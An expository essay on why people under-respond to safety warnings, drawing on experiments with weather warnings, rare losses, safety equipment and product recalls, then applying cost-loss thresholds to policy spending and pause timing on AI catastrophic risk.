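The road games kept the penalty fixed within each experiment. Mu, Kaplan and Dankers, in *Decision Making With Risk-Based Weather Warnings*, instead varied the loss and kept the response cost fixed. Experimenters have rarely done this with alarms. The participants, 341 students at the University of Exeter, played 60 rounds. In each round, they received a storm warning and decided whether to pay 500 tokens to move a product into a warehouse. If they didn't move it and the storm came, they lost between 300 and 1,800 tokens.

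The warnings copied those of the UK's Met Office, which places each storm on a grid of likelihood and impact and gives it a colour from green to red. One group saw the storm's exact position on the grid, another saw the grid and the colour, and a third saw only the colour. All participants knew how much damage each level of storm would do, but they had to learn from experience that the four levels of likelihood meant chances of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.

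Given the information in their warning, participants made the best choice in 83% of rounds when they saw the exact position, 79% when they saw the grid and colour, and 80% when they saw the colour alone. The next table breaks the results down by damage. Its last two columns follow from the error rates that Mu and colleagues report and the balance between the two kinds of error.

| Damage, from mildest to worst storm | Made the best choice | Moved needlessly | Should have moved but didn't |
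|---|---|---|---|
| 300 to 1,200 | 79% | 14% | 7% |
| 600 to 1,800 | 85% | 5% | 11% |
| 925 to 1,075 | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| 300 to 1,700, rising steeply | 85% | 9% | 6% |

Participants protected slightly too much overall, except in the second row, where the damages were highest. They seem to have adjusted too little to the size of the loss.

However, much of the reversal comes from how often each mistake was possible. With high damages, moving was the best choice in roughly 80% to 90% of rounds, depending on the warning format, so participants had few chances to move needlessly. With low damages, it was best in only 53% to 60%. At both damage levels, participants failed to move in about one in eight of the rounds in which they should have. They erred more often when they should have stayed put, moving in about a third of those rounds with low damages and at least a fifth with high damages.

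Participants responded to the damages, but only about half as much as they should have. From the first row to the second, the share of rounds in which they moved rose by 12 to 16 percentage points, when it should have risen by 26 to 30. Occasional careless choices would also shrink this increase, because they add needless moves in one row and missed moves in the other. Participants had little financial reason to be careful, since the 500-token moving cost was worth 25 pence and only 5 of the 60 rounds counted towards their pay.

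Participants leaned toward protecting in the Exeter game and against it in the original road game, perhaps because bad weather was much more common in Exeter. Storms came in about 60% of the Exeter rounds, while the temperature in the road game fell to freezing on about a quarter of the nights with accurate forecasts. Participants who learned from recent results would therefore often have seen a reason to protect in Exeter, but seldom in the road game.

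### Why experience makes rare losses seem rarer

Greg Barron and Ido Erev (2003) studied this kind of learning in a task that didn't involve weather. People chose repeatedly between a safe option and a risky one, and learned the payoffs only from the results. The second row of the table is a protection decision, in which people could either lose 3 for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better on average, but people took the risk 60% of the time.

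| Safe option | Risky option | Chose the risky option | Predicted by recalling five results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 3 | 10% chance of gaining 32 | 28% | 41% |
| Lose 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 60% | 59% |
| Gain 9 | 90% chance of gaining 10 | 56% | 59% |
| Lose 9 | 90% chance of losing 10 | 37% | 41% |

The last column gives the predictions of a simple rule, in which a person recalls five past results of the risky option at random and picks whichever option would have done better over those five. In the second row, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the five results include no loss, in which case the person takes the risk. The rule is far off in the first row but within four percentage points in the others.

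These choices also help test LeClerc's suggestion that participants left the roads unsalted because people tend to gamble when every option involves a loss. In the fourth row, both options involve losses and have the same average, but people chose the sure loss 63% of the time. If people generally preferred to gamble with losses, they would have chosen the gamble more often. Neglect of the rare result explains both rows, because in the fourth row the rare result is escaping without a loss.

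People who read the odds tend to make the opposite mistake. Haines, Kvam and Turner (2023), in *Explaining the description-experience gap in risky decision-making*, review evidence that people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are when someone describes them, and smaller when they learn them from experience. They discuss three possible causes:

- People see too few results. Someone who samples a 10% risk five times will most likely never see the loss.
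- People give more weight to recent results, and a rare loss is seldom among them.
- People may weigh a probability differently when they have learned it from experience. A difference remained in experiments where the results people saw matched the true odds, and a meta-analysis of more than 6,000 participants reached a similar conclusion.

Haines and colleagues argue that models of learning and memory can explain much of what looks like a different weighting of probabilities. In one such model, people revise their estimate of a risk after every result:

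new estimate = old estimate + A × (result − old estimate).

The result is 1 if the loss happened and 0 if it didn't, and A is the learning rate. If A is 0.2, a single loss raises the estimate to at least 20%, and each quiet day then lowers it by a fifth. After ten quiet days, an estimate of 20% falls to about 2%, even if the true risk is still 10%. A person who learns this way may protect too much just after a loss and too little the rest of the time.

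Two studies that Haines and colleagues discuss found the reverse of the usual pattern, with people giving rare results more weight after experience than after a description. In one of them, the reversal appeared when both options were risky, and the usual pattern appeared when one was certain. Protection at a known price is a certain option, so the usual pattern seems the better guide to warnings.

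Feedback can also outweigh a description that people can still see. According to Erev, people at first give too much weight to rare outcomes when a risk is described to them, but feedback leads most of them to behave as if "it won't happen to me". This fits the road game, where participants read the chance of freezing every night and still salted too seldom. It fits the very cold night less well, because participants had never experienced one, so a described chance of 10% to 31% should have worried them more than it did. But they had spent weeks seeing that forecast dangers didn't occur, and may have expected the same of this new one.

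Yechiam, Erev and Barron (2006) describe a similar change outside the laboratory. In the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars in Israel paid extra for a radio with a detachable front panel, which made the radio less attractive to thieves. After two weeks, most of them had stopped removing the panel. They chose the radio based on a described risk, but decided whether to use the panel after many days without a theft. They may also have found the panel tedious to carry around, so the example cannot separate the effect of a lower perceived risk from that of a higher response cost.

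### Frequent small penalties and rare large ones

If people rely on a few past results, the frequency of a loss should affect them more than its size. Suppose protection costs 5, and one danger carries a 20% chance of losing 50 while another carries a 2% chance of losing 500. An unprotected person loses 10 on average from either danger, so protection is equally worthwhile against both. Someone who recalls five results will recall no loss 33% of the time for the first danger and 90% of the time for the second. Raising the second loss to 5,000 makes protection ten times as valuable, but this person will still ignore the danger 90% of the time.

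Kinneret Teodorescu and colleagues (2021) tested a similar prediction with fines for breaking rules. In four experiments, 816 students and online participants repeatedly faced a temptation to commit a violation. Giving up the violation is like a response cost, and the fine is the loss. One policy combined frequent inspections with small fines, and the other combined rare inspections with large fines. The average penalty for a violation was the same under both, but the first policy was more effective. The American Technion Society, reporting the study, contrasts this result with classic economic theories in which severity matters most for deterrence.

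Risk aversion would have produced the opposite result, since a risk-averse person should fear a rare large fine more than frequent small ones with the same average cost. Besides reliance on small samples, prospect theory could also explain the result. If the pain of a fine grows more slowly than its size, as the theory assumes, even people who knew the inspection rate exactly would be more willing to risk the rare large fine.

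Severe penalties could still work indirectly if people took them as a sign of closer inspection. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) found no evidence that people do. When sanctions were a deliberate choice, enforcers in their experiment chose higher chances of detection alongside higher sanctions, but potential offenders' average estimate of the chance of being caught barely changed with the size of the sanction.

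A more certain penalty can also be too high. Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, gave people a safe option, which earned the most on average, and two risky ones. They then taxed the more attractive risky option. Some tax made people choose more safely, but too much made them choose less safely. One possible reason is that a high tax drives people to the other risky option, which also looks good as long as its rare loss doesn't occur.

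People do sometimes take the size of a loss into account. The Exeter students changed their choices when the damages changed, but they could read the damages on the screen in every round, and storms were common. People seem most likely to neglect the size of a loss when it is rare and they have to learn about it by experiencing it.

### When protection depends on the neighbours

In the experiments described so far, people who paid for protection were fully protected. In *The biosecurity collective-risk social dilemma*, by Hurlstone, McKie and colleagues, each player's protection also depends on whether the others pay. Four players each own an apple orchard that brings in $25 a season, and each decides whether to pay $10 for protection against pests. An outbreak becomes more likely as fewer owners pay, and if one starts, it destroys the whole crop in all four orchards, including those of the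 owners who paid.

The table shows the incentives in the higher-risk version of the game. The gains are the average value of the crops saved when one more owner pays.

| Neighbours who pay | Chance of an outbreak if the fourth owner does not pay | Chance if the fourth owner pays | Gain to that owner | Gain to all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 49% | $2.50 | $10 |
| 1 | 49% | 36% | $3.25 | $13 |
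| 2 | 36% | 20% | $4.00 | $16 |
| 3 | 20% | 0% | $5.00 | $20 |

Protection costs an owner $10 and returns at most $5, whatever the neighbours do, so someone who thinks only of the current season's income should never pay for it. After production costs of $5, however, each owner earns $10 a season if all four pay and an average of $5.25 if nobody does. Owners who understand the odds perfectly can still leave the group with too little protection, so unprotected orchards alone do not show that anyone has misjudged the risk.

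In the lower-risk version, the chance of an outbreak is 34% when nobody pays. Each owner then earns an average of $11.50 a season, more than the $10 they would earn if everyone paid. The group is better off accepting the risk, so an experimenter who assumed that more protection is always better would count a sensible decision as a failure.

The players stay together for 15 seasons at each level of risk and see who paid after every season, so they have a reason to cooperate that they would not have in a single season. If three neighbours are paying in the higher-risk version, an owner who stops gains an average of $5 that season. But if the neighbours then stop too, the owner's average income drops from $10 to $5.25 a season, and after two more seasons the losses outweigh the gain. Hurlstone and colleagues also let some groups chat for two minutes before the first, sixth and eleventh seasons.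 Players could promise to pay but could not offer each other money, so their promises depended on trust and on the threat that the others would stop paying.

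## Effort and inconvenience in safety-warning experiments

Every owner in the orchard game could read the price of protection and the chance of an outbreak, but people who see a safety sign usually don't know how much trouble it will be to comply or how likely they are to be harmed. If the sign tells them to wear goggles or use another door, the response cost is an hour of mild discomfort or a short walk. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people use equipment and surroundings, have varied this cost by moving the goggles or the door. Heiden Associates' *Recall Effectiveness Research* (2003), a literature review for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, covers many of their experiments.

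### Moving the safety equipment

Dingus, Hathaway and Hunn (1991) discreetly watched 920 racquetball players. Signs on the court door and on the front wall inside warned of eye injuries, gave statistics about them and told players to wear eye protection. Some players found a box of goggles just outside every court. Others could get goggles at a checkout booth 60 feet away, and a third group had no goggles on site. In a second experiment, Dingus and colleagues gave people a cleaning product to use at home for a week, with or without the gloves its label told them to wear.

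Wogalter, Allison and McKenna (1989) had students carry out tasks in a chemistry laboratory, with written instructions to put on a mask and gloves. These lay either on the laboratory table or in an adjacent room. The table shows how many people complied in each experiment, as reported by Heiden Associates.

| Equipment | Within reach | A short walk away | Not supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goggles for racquetball | 60% | 0% | 0% |
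| Gloves for a household cleaner | About 87% | – | 25% |
| Mask and gloves in a laboratory | Most | A few | – |

The last column partly measures who owned the equipment. A racquetball player with no goggles could obey the sign only by not playing, and the 25% who wore gloves with the cleaner must have found their own. Comparing the box with the booth is more informative because both groups could have complied.

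An earlier field experiment (Wogalter, Godfrey and colleagues, 1987) tested a sign warning that a door was broken and could cause injury. The sign had almost no effect unless another door was within several feet.

However, a box of goggles beside the door reminds players to wear them as well as saving them a walk. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) concludes that warnings work best when they are close to the hazard in time and space, and cites experiments in which people complied more often when they had to handle the warning to use the product. The box may therefore have worked as a second warning, in which case the drop from 60% to zero overstates the effect of the walk.

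Outside the laboratory, the effects of convenience look smaller. The economists Murphy and Rubin found that, among about 100 product recalls from the early 1980s, those that offered a repair at home had a success rate 14 percentage points higher than those that asked people to return the product. *Factors affecting healthcare workers’ compliance with social and behavioural infection control measures* describes a study in which hospital staff used protective eyewear and gloves more when these were available at the point of care, but did not do the same with respirators, surgical masks or gowns. One possible reason is that keeping a respirator within reach does not make it easier to breathe through.

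### Why a short walk matters more than triple pay

These results seem to contradict those from the detection tasks, where participants adjusted too little to large differences in reward. At a d′ of 1.5, someone with a neutral criterion picks the better-paid answer on 50% of trials. When that answer pays three times as much, the best policy is to pick it on 71% of trials, but someone with the typical criterion of 0.23 picks it on only 57%. Tripling the reward therefore changed about 7 answers in 100, while a 60-foot walk seems to have deterred everyone who would otherwise have worn goggles.

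Part of the contrast comes from the form of the tasks. In the dot task, the evidence differed from trial to trial, and the reward mattered only when the evidence was fairly weak. All the racquetball players saw the same sign. If every player had thought goggles were barely worth wearing, a small extra inconvenience would have stopped them all from wearing them.

A rough calculation shows why that is hard to believe of so many people. Suppose a player would pay $2 to avoid the discomfort of wearing goggles for a game, an eye injury is as bad as losing $10,000, and goggles always prevent it. By the cost-loss rule, goggles are worth wearing if the chance of injury is above 1 in 5,000 per game. Walking to the booth and back takes about half a minute, which is worth 17 cents at $20 an hour, so it raises the threshold only to about 1 in 4,600. Only a player whose estimate of the risk lies between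 those two figures should wear goggles from the box but not fetch them from the booth.

The dollar amounts are invented, but the two thresholds stay close together as long as the walk is a small part of the total cost. Borrowing goggles may have been more trouble than the distance suggests, since a player might have had to ask a clerk and keep an opponent waiting. If that trouble added $2 to the cost, the threshold would be 1 in 2,500, and anyone who thought the risk was higher should still have gone to the booth.

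The usual psychological explanation is that immediate and certain consequences change behaviour more than delayed and uncertain ones, a rule that *Why Warnings Fail* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2004) applies to safety signs. This probably explains why "Out of Order" and "Road Closed" are among the most effective signs, since anyone who ignores them soon has to turn back. By contrast, a racquetball player who ignores the eye-protection sign almost always has a pleasant game. In the dot task, both rewards were points that counted towards the same total, so neither was more immediate than the other.

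Timing can explain why people often ignore warnings, but it does not easily explain the gap between the box and the booth. The discomfort of wearing goggles is as immediate and certain as the walk. If players gave all immediate burdens ten times their proper weight, both thresholds would rise tenfold and remain proportionally as close as before.

A dislike of losing a few seconds does not explain the gap either. In the simulated chemical plant, checking an alarm took 14 seconds in one experiment and 8 in another, and participants checked only somewhat less when it took longer. A flashing alarm required them to decide about the container within five seconds, and the dot task required an answer on every trial. Racquetball players, however, could start playing without ever making a decision about the goggles. Response cost may matter most when people can avoid a response by carrying on with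 what they were doing.

### Signs that people do not read

Experimenters in the earlier tasks made sure that participants knew about the alarm or the payoffs, but people may never notice a written warning. Wogalter and colleagues describe a model in which people must notice, understand and believe a warning before their motivation to comply can affect what they do. If they fail at an early stage, the response cost cannot have influenced them.

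Friedmann (1988) measured some of these stages with 144 students who used a drain opener or a wood cleaner. The warning label was noticed by 88% of them, read by 46% and followed by 27%. Most of the students who didn't follow the label hadn't read it, so they couldn't have weighed the effort its precautions required. Only 60% of those who read the label followed it. Most of the other readers understood that the product could be dangerous but thought they could use it safely without the precautions.

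Frantz and Rhoades (1993) tested a precaution that took almost no effort. They asked 60 students and custodians to set up an office, which included filling a two-drawer file cabinet. A warning told them to fill the bottom drawer first so that the cabinet would not tip over. Nobody noticed the warning when it was on the shipping carton, but 93% did when it was on a cardboard strip across the top drawer. Across all positions, 19 of the 25 people who read at least part of the warning complied to some extent, while only 8 of the 35 who read none of it avoided filling the top drawer first. People who read labels may be more careful anyway, but compliance can clearly be low even when the response cost is low.

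In Zeitlin (1994), students used an electric chain saw. Afterwards, 87% could recall the safety instructions, but overall compliance was only 55%, and it was 41% among those who had used a chain saw before. Zeitlin attributed the differences in compliance mainly to experience and attitudes to risk. This fits the finding that people who learn about a rare loss from experience tend to underestimate it. Someone who has often used a chain saw without an accident has many safe uses to recall.

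Unread signs lower compliance in every condition, so they alone cannot explain why compliance fell when Dingus and colleagues moved the goggles from a box to a booth 60 feet away. They could explain part of the fall if players were more likely to look at the sign when the box was there, since a player who sees a box of goggles may look around for the reason.

The samples also call for some caution. The racquetball experiment was large, but people play in twos or fours and probably influence one another, so 920 players provide less evidence than 920 independent decisions. Most of the other experiments used small groups of students in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The effect appeared with goggles, gloves, masks and doors, so its direction is well supported, but there is much less reason to expect a short walk to reduce compliance to zero elsewhere.

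### Whether people responded too little

These experiments had no optimum against which to judge behaviour, because the researchers did not set the chance of injury or the value each person put on time and comfort. The players who went without goggles might have been right to do so, particularly if the risk in a single game was very small.

The comparison between the box and the booth still shows that some players made a mistake. If the two thresholds were nearly the same, the two groups should have behaved nearly alike. Either many players with a box wore goggles that were not worth the discomfort, or many players with a booth did not fetch goggles that were worth it. The experiment does not show which happened, so it is evidence of inconsistency more than of under-response.

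People who do not take the recommended action may have protected themselves in another way. In a survey after recalls of hair dryers lined with asbestos, 85% of dryer owners knew of the concern, but only 44% of those who knew checked their own dryer. About a fifth of those who checked found asbestos. Of these, 27 people, or 85%, stopped using the dryer: 5 took up the repair or other remedy on offer, 9 threw the dryer away, and 13 kept it without using it. A researcher who counted only the 5 would conclude that most owners had ignored the danger, although another 22 had avoided it with less effort than posting the dryer back. Failure to check was a more serious problem, since it may have left some owners using a dangerous dryer.

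Giving up a product is harder when people cannot easily do without it. In 1976, Corning recalled a line of electric coffee percolators. Nearly half of the owners who did not return theirs said one reason was that they had no other coffee maker, while only 4% mentioned the inconvenience of returning it. Owners had an interest in giving a respectable reason, but the difference suggests that losing the use of a product can matter more than the effort of returning it.

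Two studies also compared responses to larger and smaller losses. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly found that owners had 54% of cars repaired in recalls for serious defects and 44% in recalls for less serious ones. Viscusi and Magat showed shoppers labels for bleach and for drain opener, which is more dangerous. The labels made shoppers more willing to take precautions, but the effect was no greater for the drain opener. Both results suggest a weak response to the size of the loss, as in the detection tasks. But the shoppers only stated what they would do, and the car owners may not have known how serious their defect was.

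Wogalter's studies of how people judge products suggest that the severity of an injury affects perceived risk far more than its probability does. Participants in the dot task instead adapted more to probabilities than to rewards. The two findings are compatible because warning labels usually describe the injury in some detail but seldom include how often it happens.

### Costs that people report

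In protection motivation theory, response cost is one of five judgments people make about a threat. Threat appraisal covers how likely and how severe the danger is. Coping appraisal covers how well the recommended response works, whether the person feels able to carry it out (self-efficacy), and what it costs. Likelihood, severity, effectiveness and cost correspond to p, L, e and C in the cost-loss rule. Self-efficacy has no counterpart because the rule assumes that anyone who decides to respond can do so.

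Researchers who use the theory usually ask people to rate each of these judgments, then test how well the ratings predict intentions or behaviour. *On the perspective of doctors’ intention*, a paper about doctors who use their own devices at work, describes a study in which threat and coping appraisals were key predictors of whether people intended to follow security rules.

These ratings include inconveniences that an experimenter could not easily create by moving a box. Industrial workers who avoid hearing protection complain of heat, humidity, bulky equipment and difficulty talking to one another, according to *A Systematic Literature Review of the Factors Influencing Hearing Protection Device Usage*. Some also think hearing protection makes them less productive or even less safe. Workers face these problems for a whole shift, no matter how close the earplugs are to the machine.

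Such ratings may result from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. A worker who never wears earplugs has a reason to describe them as unbearable. Even a close relationship between reported response cost and behaviour does not show how many more workers would wear earplugs if the earplugs were more comfortable. The experiments with goggles and gloves measured fewer kinds of response cost, but the researchers varied the response cost themselves.

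### What one other person does

Wogalter, Allison and McKenna also tested whether people copy each other. In the chemistry laboratory, each participant worked alongside a confederate who was secretly working for the experimenters. Participants complied somewhat more often when the confederate put on the mask and gloves and less often when the confederate did not. This effect was modest compared with that of moving the equipment to the next room. *Warning compliance* (McKenna, 1988), a thesis supervised by Wogalter on the same design, reports that one other person could shift compliance in either direction, whether complying took less effort or more.

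The effect was much larger in a women's dormitory, where a sign warned that the elevator might stick between floors. Most people used the elevator anyway if they were alone or if the confederate used it. When the confederate took the nearby stairs, 16 of 18 people (89%) did too, though with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 99%. The observed increase in compliance, from below half to 89%, was almost as large as the one Dingus and colleagues achieved by supplying gloves.

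The difference between the two settings makes sense if people use each other's behaviour as evidence. A sign about an elevator leaves it unclear whether the fault is real, and someone who knows the building and takes the stairs may seem to confirm it. The stairs were also close by, so a small increase in perceived danger could be enough to justify using them. In the laboratory, a confederate wearing a mask could make the danger seem more real but could not shorten the distance to the equipment. People may also have taken the stairs because they felt awkward about parting from the confederate at the elevator door, not because they thought the elevator was dangerous.

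Other people can influence compliance without being unanimous. *Extending Knowledge of the Effects of Social Influence in Warning Compliance* (2000) describes three experiments. In the last, participants saw either most of a group of confederates use protective equipment or most of them go without it, and they tended to follow the majority.

Social influence could also help explain the sharp drop on the racquetball courts. If a box at the door persuades a few players to put on goggles, their opponents and people waiting for a court may copy them. If the walk to the booth deters those few, the others see nobody wearing goggles. A small inconvenience could then greatly reduce compliance, even if it directly changed few people's minds. Dingus and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it accounts for the drop without assuming that hundreds of players were close to going without goggles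 anyway.

### A request to stop using the phone

The warnings described so far asked people to protect themselves. During a disaster, people may also have to limit their phone use so that others can be rescued, because photos, videos and calls can overload a mobile network that rescuers and victims need. In three online experiments, researchers showed people a mock emergency alert that, in most versions, asked them to use their phones only for text messages, then asked which of five functions they would still use: navigation, streaming, social media, taking pictures and recording video.

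Between 55% and 62% of participants, depending on the experiment, said they would use at least one. Rewording the alert made little difference, even when the new wording explained how the sacrifice would help others. Age mattered more, with compliance in the second experiment ranging from 32% in the youngest group to 50% in the oldest.

Agreeing to follow an imaginary alert takes no effort, so people might be expected to promise more than they would do. However, the measure was strict. It counted people who planned to use only the phone's map as refusing, although someone driving away from a hurricane may have good reason to use it. The researchers also did not isolate the response cost by varying how long or how much people had to give up. The first experiment found no reliable difference between requests for four hours and requests for an indefinite period, but it had too few participants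 to detect a modest one.

When an alert asks people not to send photos, one person's photos hardly affect the network, and most of the benefit of complying goes to strangers. People can therefore believe the alert completely and still refuse. In the third experiment, the researchers tried to give people a private reason to comply. Some alerts offered half off the next phone bill, and others warned that the network would collapse for 24 hours if people ignored the request. Neither did reliably better than an appeal to help others, although the experiment was large enough to detect fairly small effects. The researchers suggest that habit may be stronger than any of these incentives. But the discount and the storm were both imaginary, and participants may have answered by picturing what they usually do with their phones, without working out what half a phone bill was worth to them.

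## What would count as too little response to an AI warning

Dingus and colleagues could not say whether racquetball players who skipped protective goggles were careless, because nobody had quantified the risk of injury or the discomfort of wearing them. The same problem arises when a government does not act on a warning about AI. The government has done too little only if the benefits of some available measure outweighed its drawbacks.

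### A threshold for measures that remove part of the risk

Let p be the probability of catastrophe if the government does nothing, L the loss, C the cost of the measure and e the share of the risk it removes. As with any response that prevents only part of the loss, the measure pays when

p > C/(eL).

The examples in the table are invented and use a loss of 50 years of economic output. The rule might require companies to have outsiders test an AI model before release, and the pause would temporarily halt the training of more capable models.

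| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Pays above a probability of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 2% of a year's output | 10% | 0.4% |
| Rule that mostly creates paperwork | 2% of a year's output | 0.1% | 40% |
| Pause that achieves little | Half a year's output | 2% | 50% |
| Pause that researchers use well | Half a year's output | 20% | 5% |

In the first and third rows, anyone who puts the probability of catastrophe between 0.4% and 50% should adopt the rule and reject the pause. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% and someone who thinks it is 40% should therefore vote the same way on both measures, even though they disagree enormously about AI. The other two rows show that a cheap rule can be a bad choice and an expensive pause a good one, depending on how much each reduces the risk (e).

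### What under-adjustment would do to the thresholds

Suppose people allow fully for the probability of catastrophe but shift their threshold for the payoffs by only about 0.3 of the best amount, as Zheng and colleagues' participants did in the dot task. Someone who ignored the payoffs would act when catastrophe was more likely than not, a threshold of 50%. On the log-odds scale, that threshold is 0 and the best threshold for the rule, 0.4%, is −5.52. Three tenths of the way from 0 to −5.52 is −1.66, so these people would act when the probability of catastrophe was above about 16%.

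A person with this threshold would reject the rule at a 10% risk of catastrophe. The rule would cost a fiftieth of a year's output and save half a year's output on average (10% of 10% of 50 years), so rejecting it would be a serious under-response. The threshold for the pause that achieves little would not move, because its best value is already 50% and no adjustment is needed. If that pause removed only 1.5% of the risk, the best threshold would be 67% and the under-adjusted one 55%, so people would be slightly too willing to pause. On this arithmetic, under-adjustment leads people to neglect measures that cost little for what they achieve, whether or not they are expensive in absolute terms.

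The 16% figure is an illustration, not a forecast, because the dot task had reward odds of 3 to 1, the rule's threshold corresponds to odds of 249 to 1, and nobody has shown that people cover the same fraction of the distance at both. Whether the shortfall would persist at high stakes also depends on its cause.

People also come closer to the best threshold in some protection decisions. In the gremlin experiment, protection was worth buying when the risk was above 25%. Someone who made 0.3 of the required shift would have bought it only once the risk reached 42%, but 70% of subjects bought it at 30%. In the road game, the participants who described a cut-off put it at 31% on average, and the best cut-off was 17%. They made about half the required shift, which for the AI rule would put the threshold at 6%.

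The 50% starting point comes from tasks in which neither answer was the default. A legislature that does nothing keeps the existing law, so its starting point could be well above 50%. The legislature can also ask economists to work out the threshold, whereas participants in the dot task had no time to work it out.

### How much to spend on making AI safer

US government agencies value a statistical life at around $10 million. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones (2025) builds on this calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* and compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

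In Jones's baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. In the March 2025 draft, Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Jones gives no weight to future generations in any of these calculations.

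However, the baseline result does not pass the cost-loss test. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of output and removes a third of the risk. Jones values the remaining lives at stake at roughly 120 years of output. The spending therefore passes the test only if the risk is above 1.58 ÷ (⅓ × 120), or about 4%, which is four times the risk that Jones assumes. The formula seems to include ten years of spending in the fall in risk but only one year of lost consumption in the cost.

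Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The answer of 15.8% of GDP a year then applies to a 10% risk, while a 5% risk justifies 8.3% and the best amount for a 1% risk is zero. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though the questions were not limited to the next decade. Someone who accepts those estimates can still justify large sums, but Jones's argument that even a 1% risk is enough requires spending to be more effective, or life to be valued more highly, than the baseline assumes.

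Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also calculate that a planner would pay a large sum to avoid a risk of about 1%, giving up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever. But the payment in their comparison removes the risk completely (e is 1), which no available measure does. They also consider AI that raises economic growth to 30% a year, so a catastrophe would destroy an extremely rich future.

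In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate that the United States could fund a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters for less than $400 billion over a decade, and that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define such a catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, or about five in nine. The package would therefore save at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

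With those cautious values, the package's benefits match its cost if it lowers the risk by 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley put the total risk at about 1.85% over the decade, so the package has to remove only about 3% of it. They think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. They don't measure this effect, but they argue that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds that fit the evidence about our own, which they call a low bar.

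AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package, so we can infer little about AI from the package's overall ratio. But at the same values, $10 billion is worth spending if it has a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. A critic would have to think AI safety research is almost useless, or harmful, to reject the spending on cost.

### What it costs to wait

Jones assumes that AI will be developed, and Shulman and Thornley do not estimate the cost of a pause, though they warn that very cautious regulation of technology could deprive people of cures for diseases. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, treats the loss of such cures as the main harm of delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI that far surpassed human abilities might prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing.

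Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left to live. With it, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. The cut-off is this high because the assumed gain in lifespan is so large, and it would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years.

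A pause is better modeled as a delay than as a permanent ban. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research reduces the risk from AI by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying of other causes. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about eight months, when the risk has fallen to 19%. The best delay is about nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and zero if it starts at 5%. When research hardly reduces the risk, waiting achieves little and the best delay is usually zero.

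These delays are probably too short, because the model assumes everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. That matches an average of 40 remaining years, but 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so few of them would die during a delay of a few years. With 0.8% in the formula, it is best to wait until the risk has fallen to about 6%, which takes roughly a decade if it starts at 20%.

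Deaths during a pause can still add a lot to its cost. Suppose the pause in the table lasts a year, and superintelligence would have saved everyone who died in that year. If each life is worth 50 years of output per head, the deaths raise the cost from 0.5 to 0.9 years of output. The threshold rises from 50% to 90% for the pause that removes 2% of the risk, and from 5% to 9% for the one that removes 20%.

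Much of the criticism of Bostrom's paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence* concerns whose lives count. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic objected that its calculation leaves out nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that considering only existing people is part of a plausible view, but not the stance he would endorse overall. He had argued in 2003 that if future generations count, even very long delays can be best if they reduce existential risk.

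People who care only about themselves may also reject the gamble, depending on what they expect to gain. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises an earlier model by Jones in which AI brings explosive growth and a risk of extinction. In this model, the growth is worth the risk only if AI greatly lengthens lives or people still get considerable satisfaction from extra income as they grow rich.

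### How much risk a pause removes

A pause stops the dangers that come with each step to a more capable system, but people remain exposed to the systems that already exist. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a model in which a pause is worthwhile only if safety researchers learn enough during it to outweigh that extra exposure. If they learn nothing, the laboratory later faces the same dangers it would have faced without the pause, and people have spent longer exposed to the existing systems.

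Longer pauses also bring diminishing returns in this model. A pause of δ months counts as (1 − e^(−mδ))/m effective months, where m is the monthly rate at which safety knowledge grows and e here is the base of natural logarithms. If m is 0.05, a 12-month pause counts as 9 effective months and a 36-month pause as about 17. Tripling the length therefore less than doubles the benefit but would roughly triple the forgone output.

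A country or company that pauses alone also has to achieve the benefits of the pause before it loses its lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader with a six-month advantage can pause for about 12 months before its rival overtakes it, though that result largely reflects an assumption about how fast the rival catches up.

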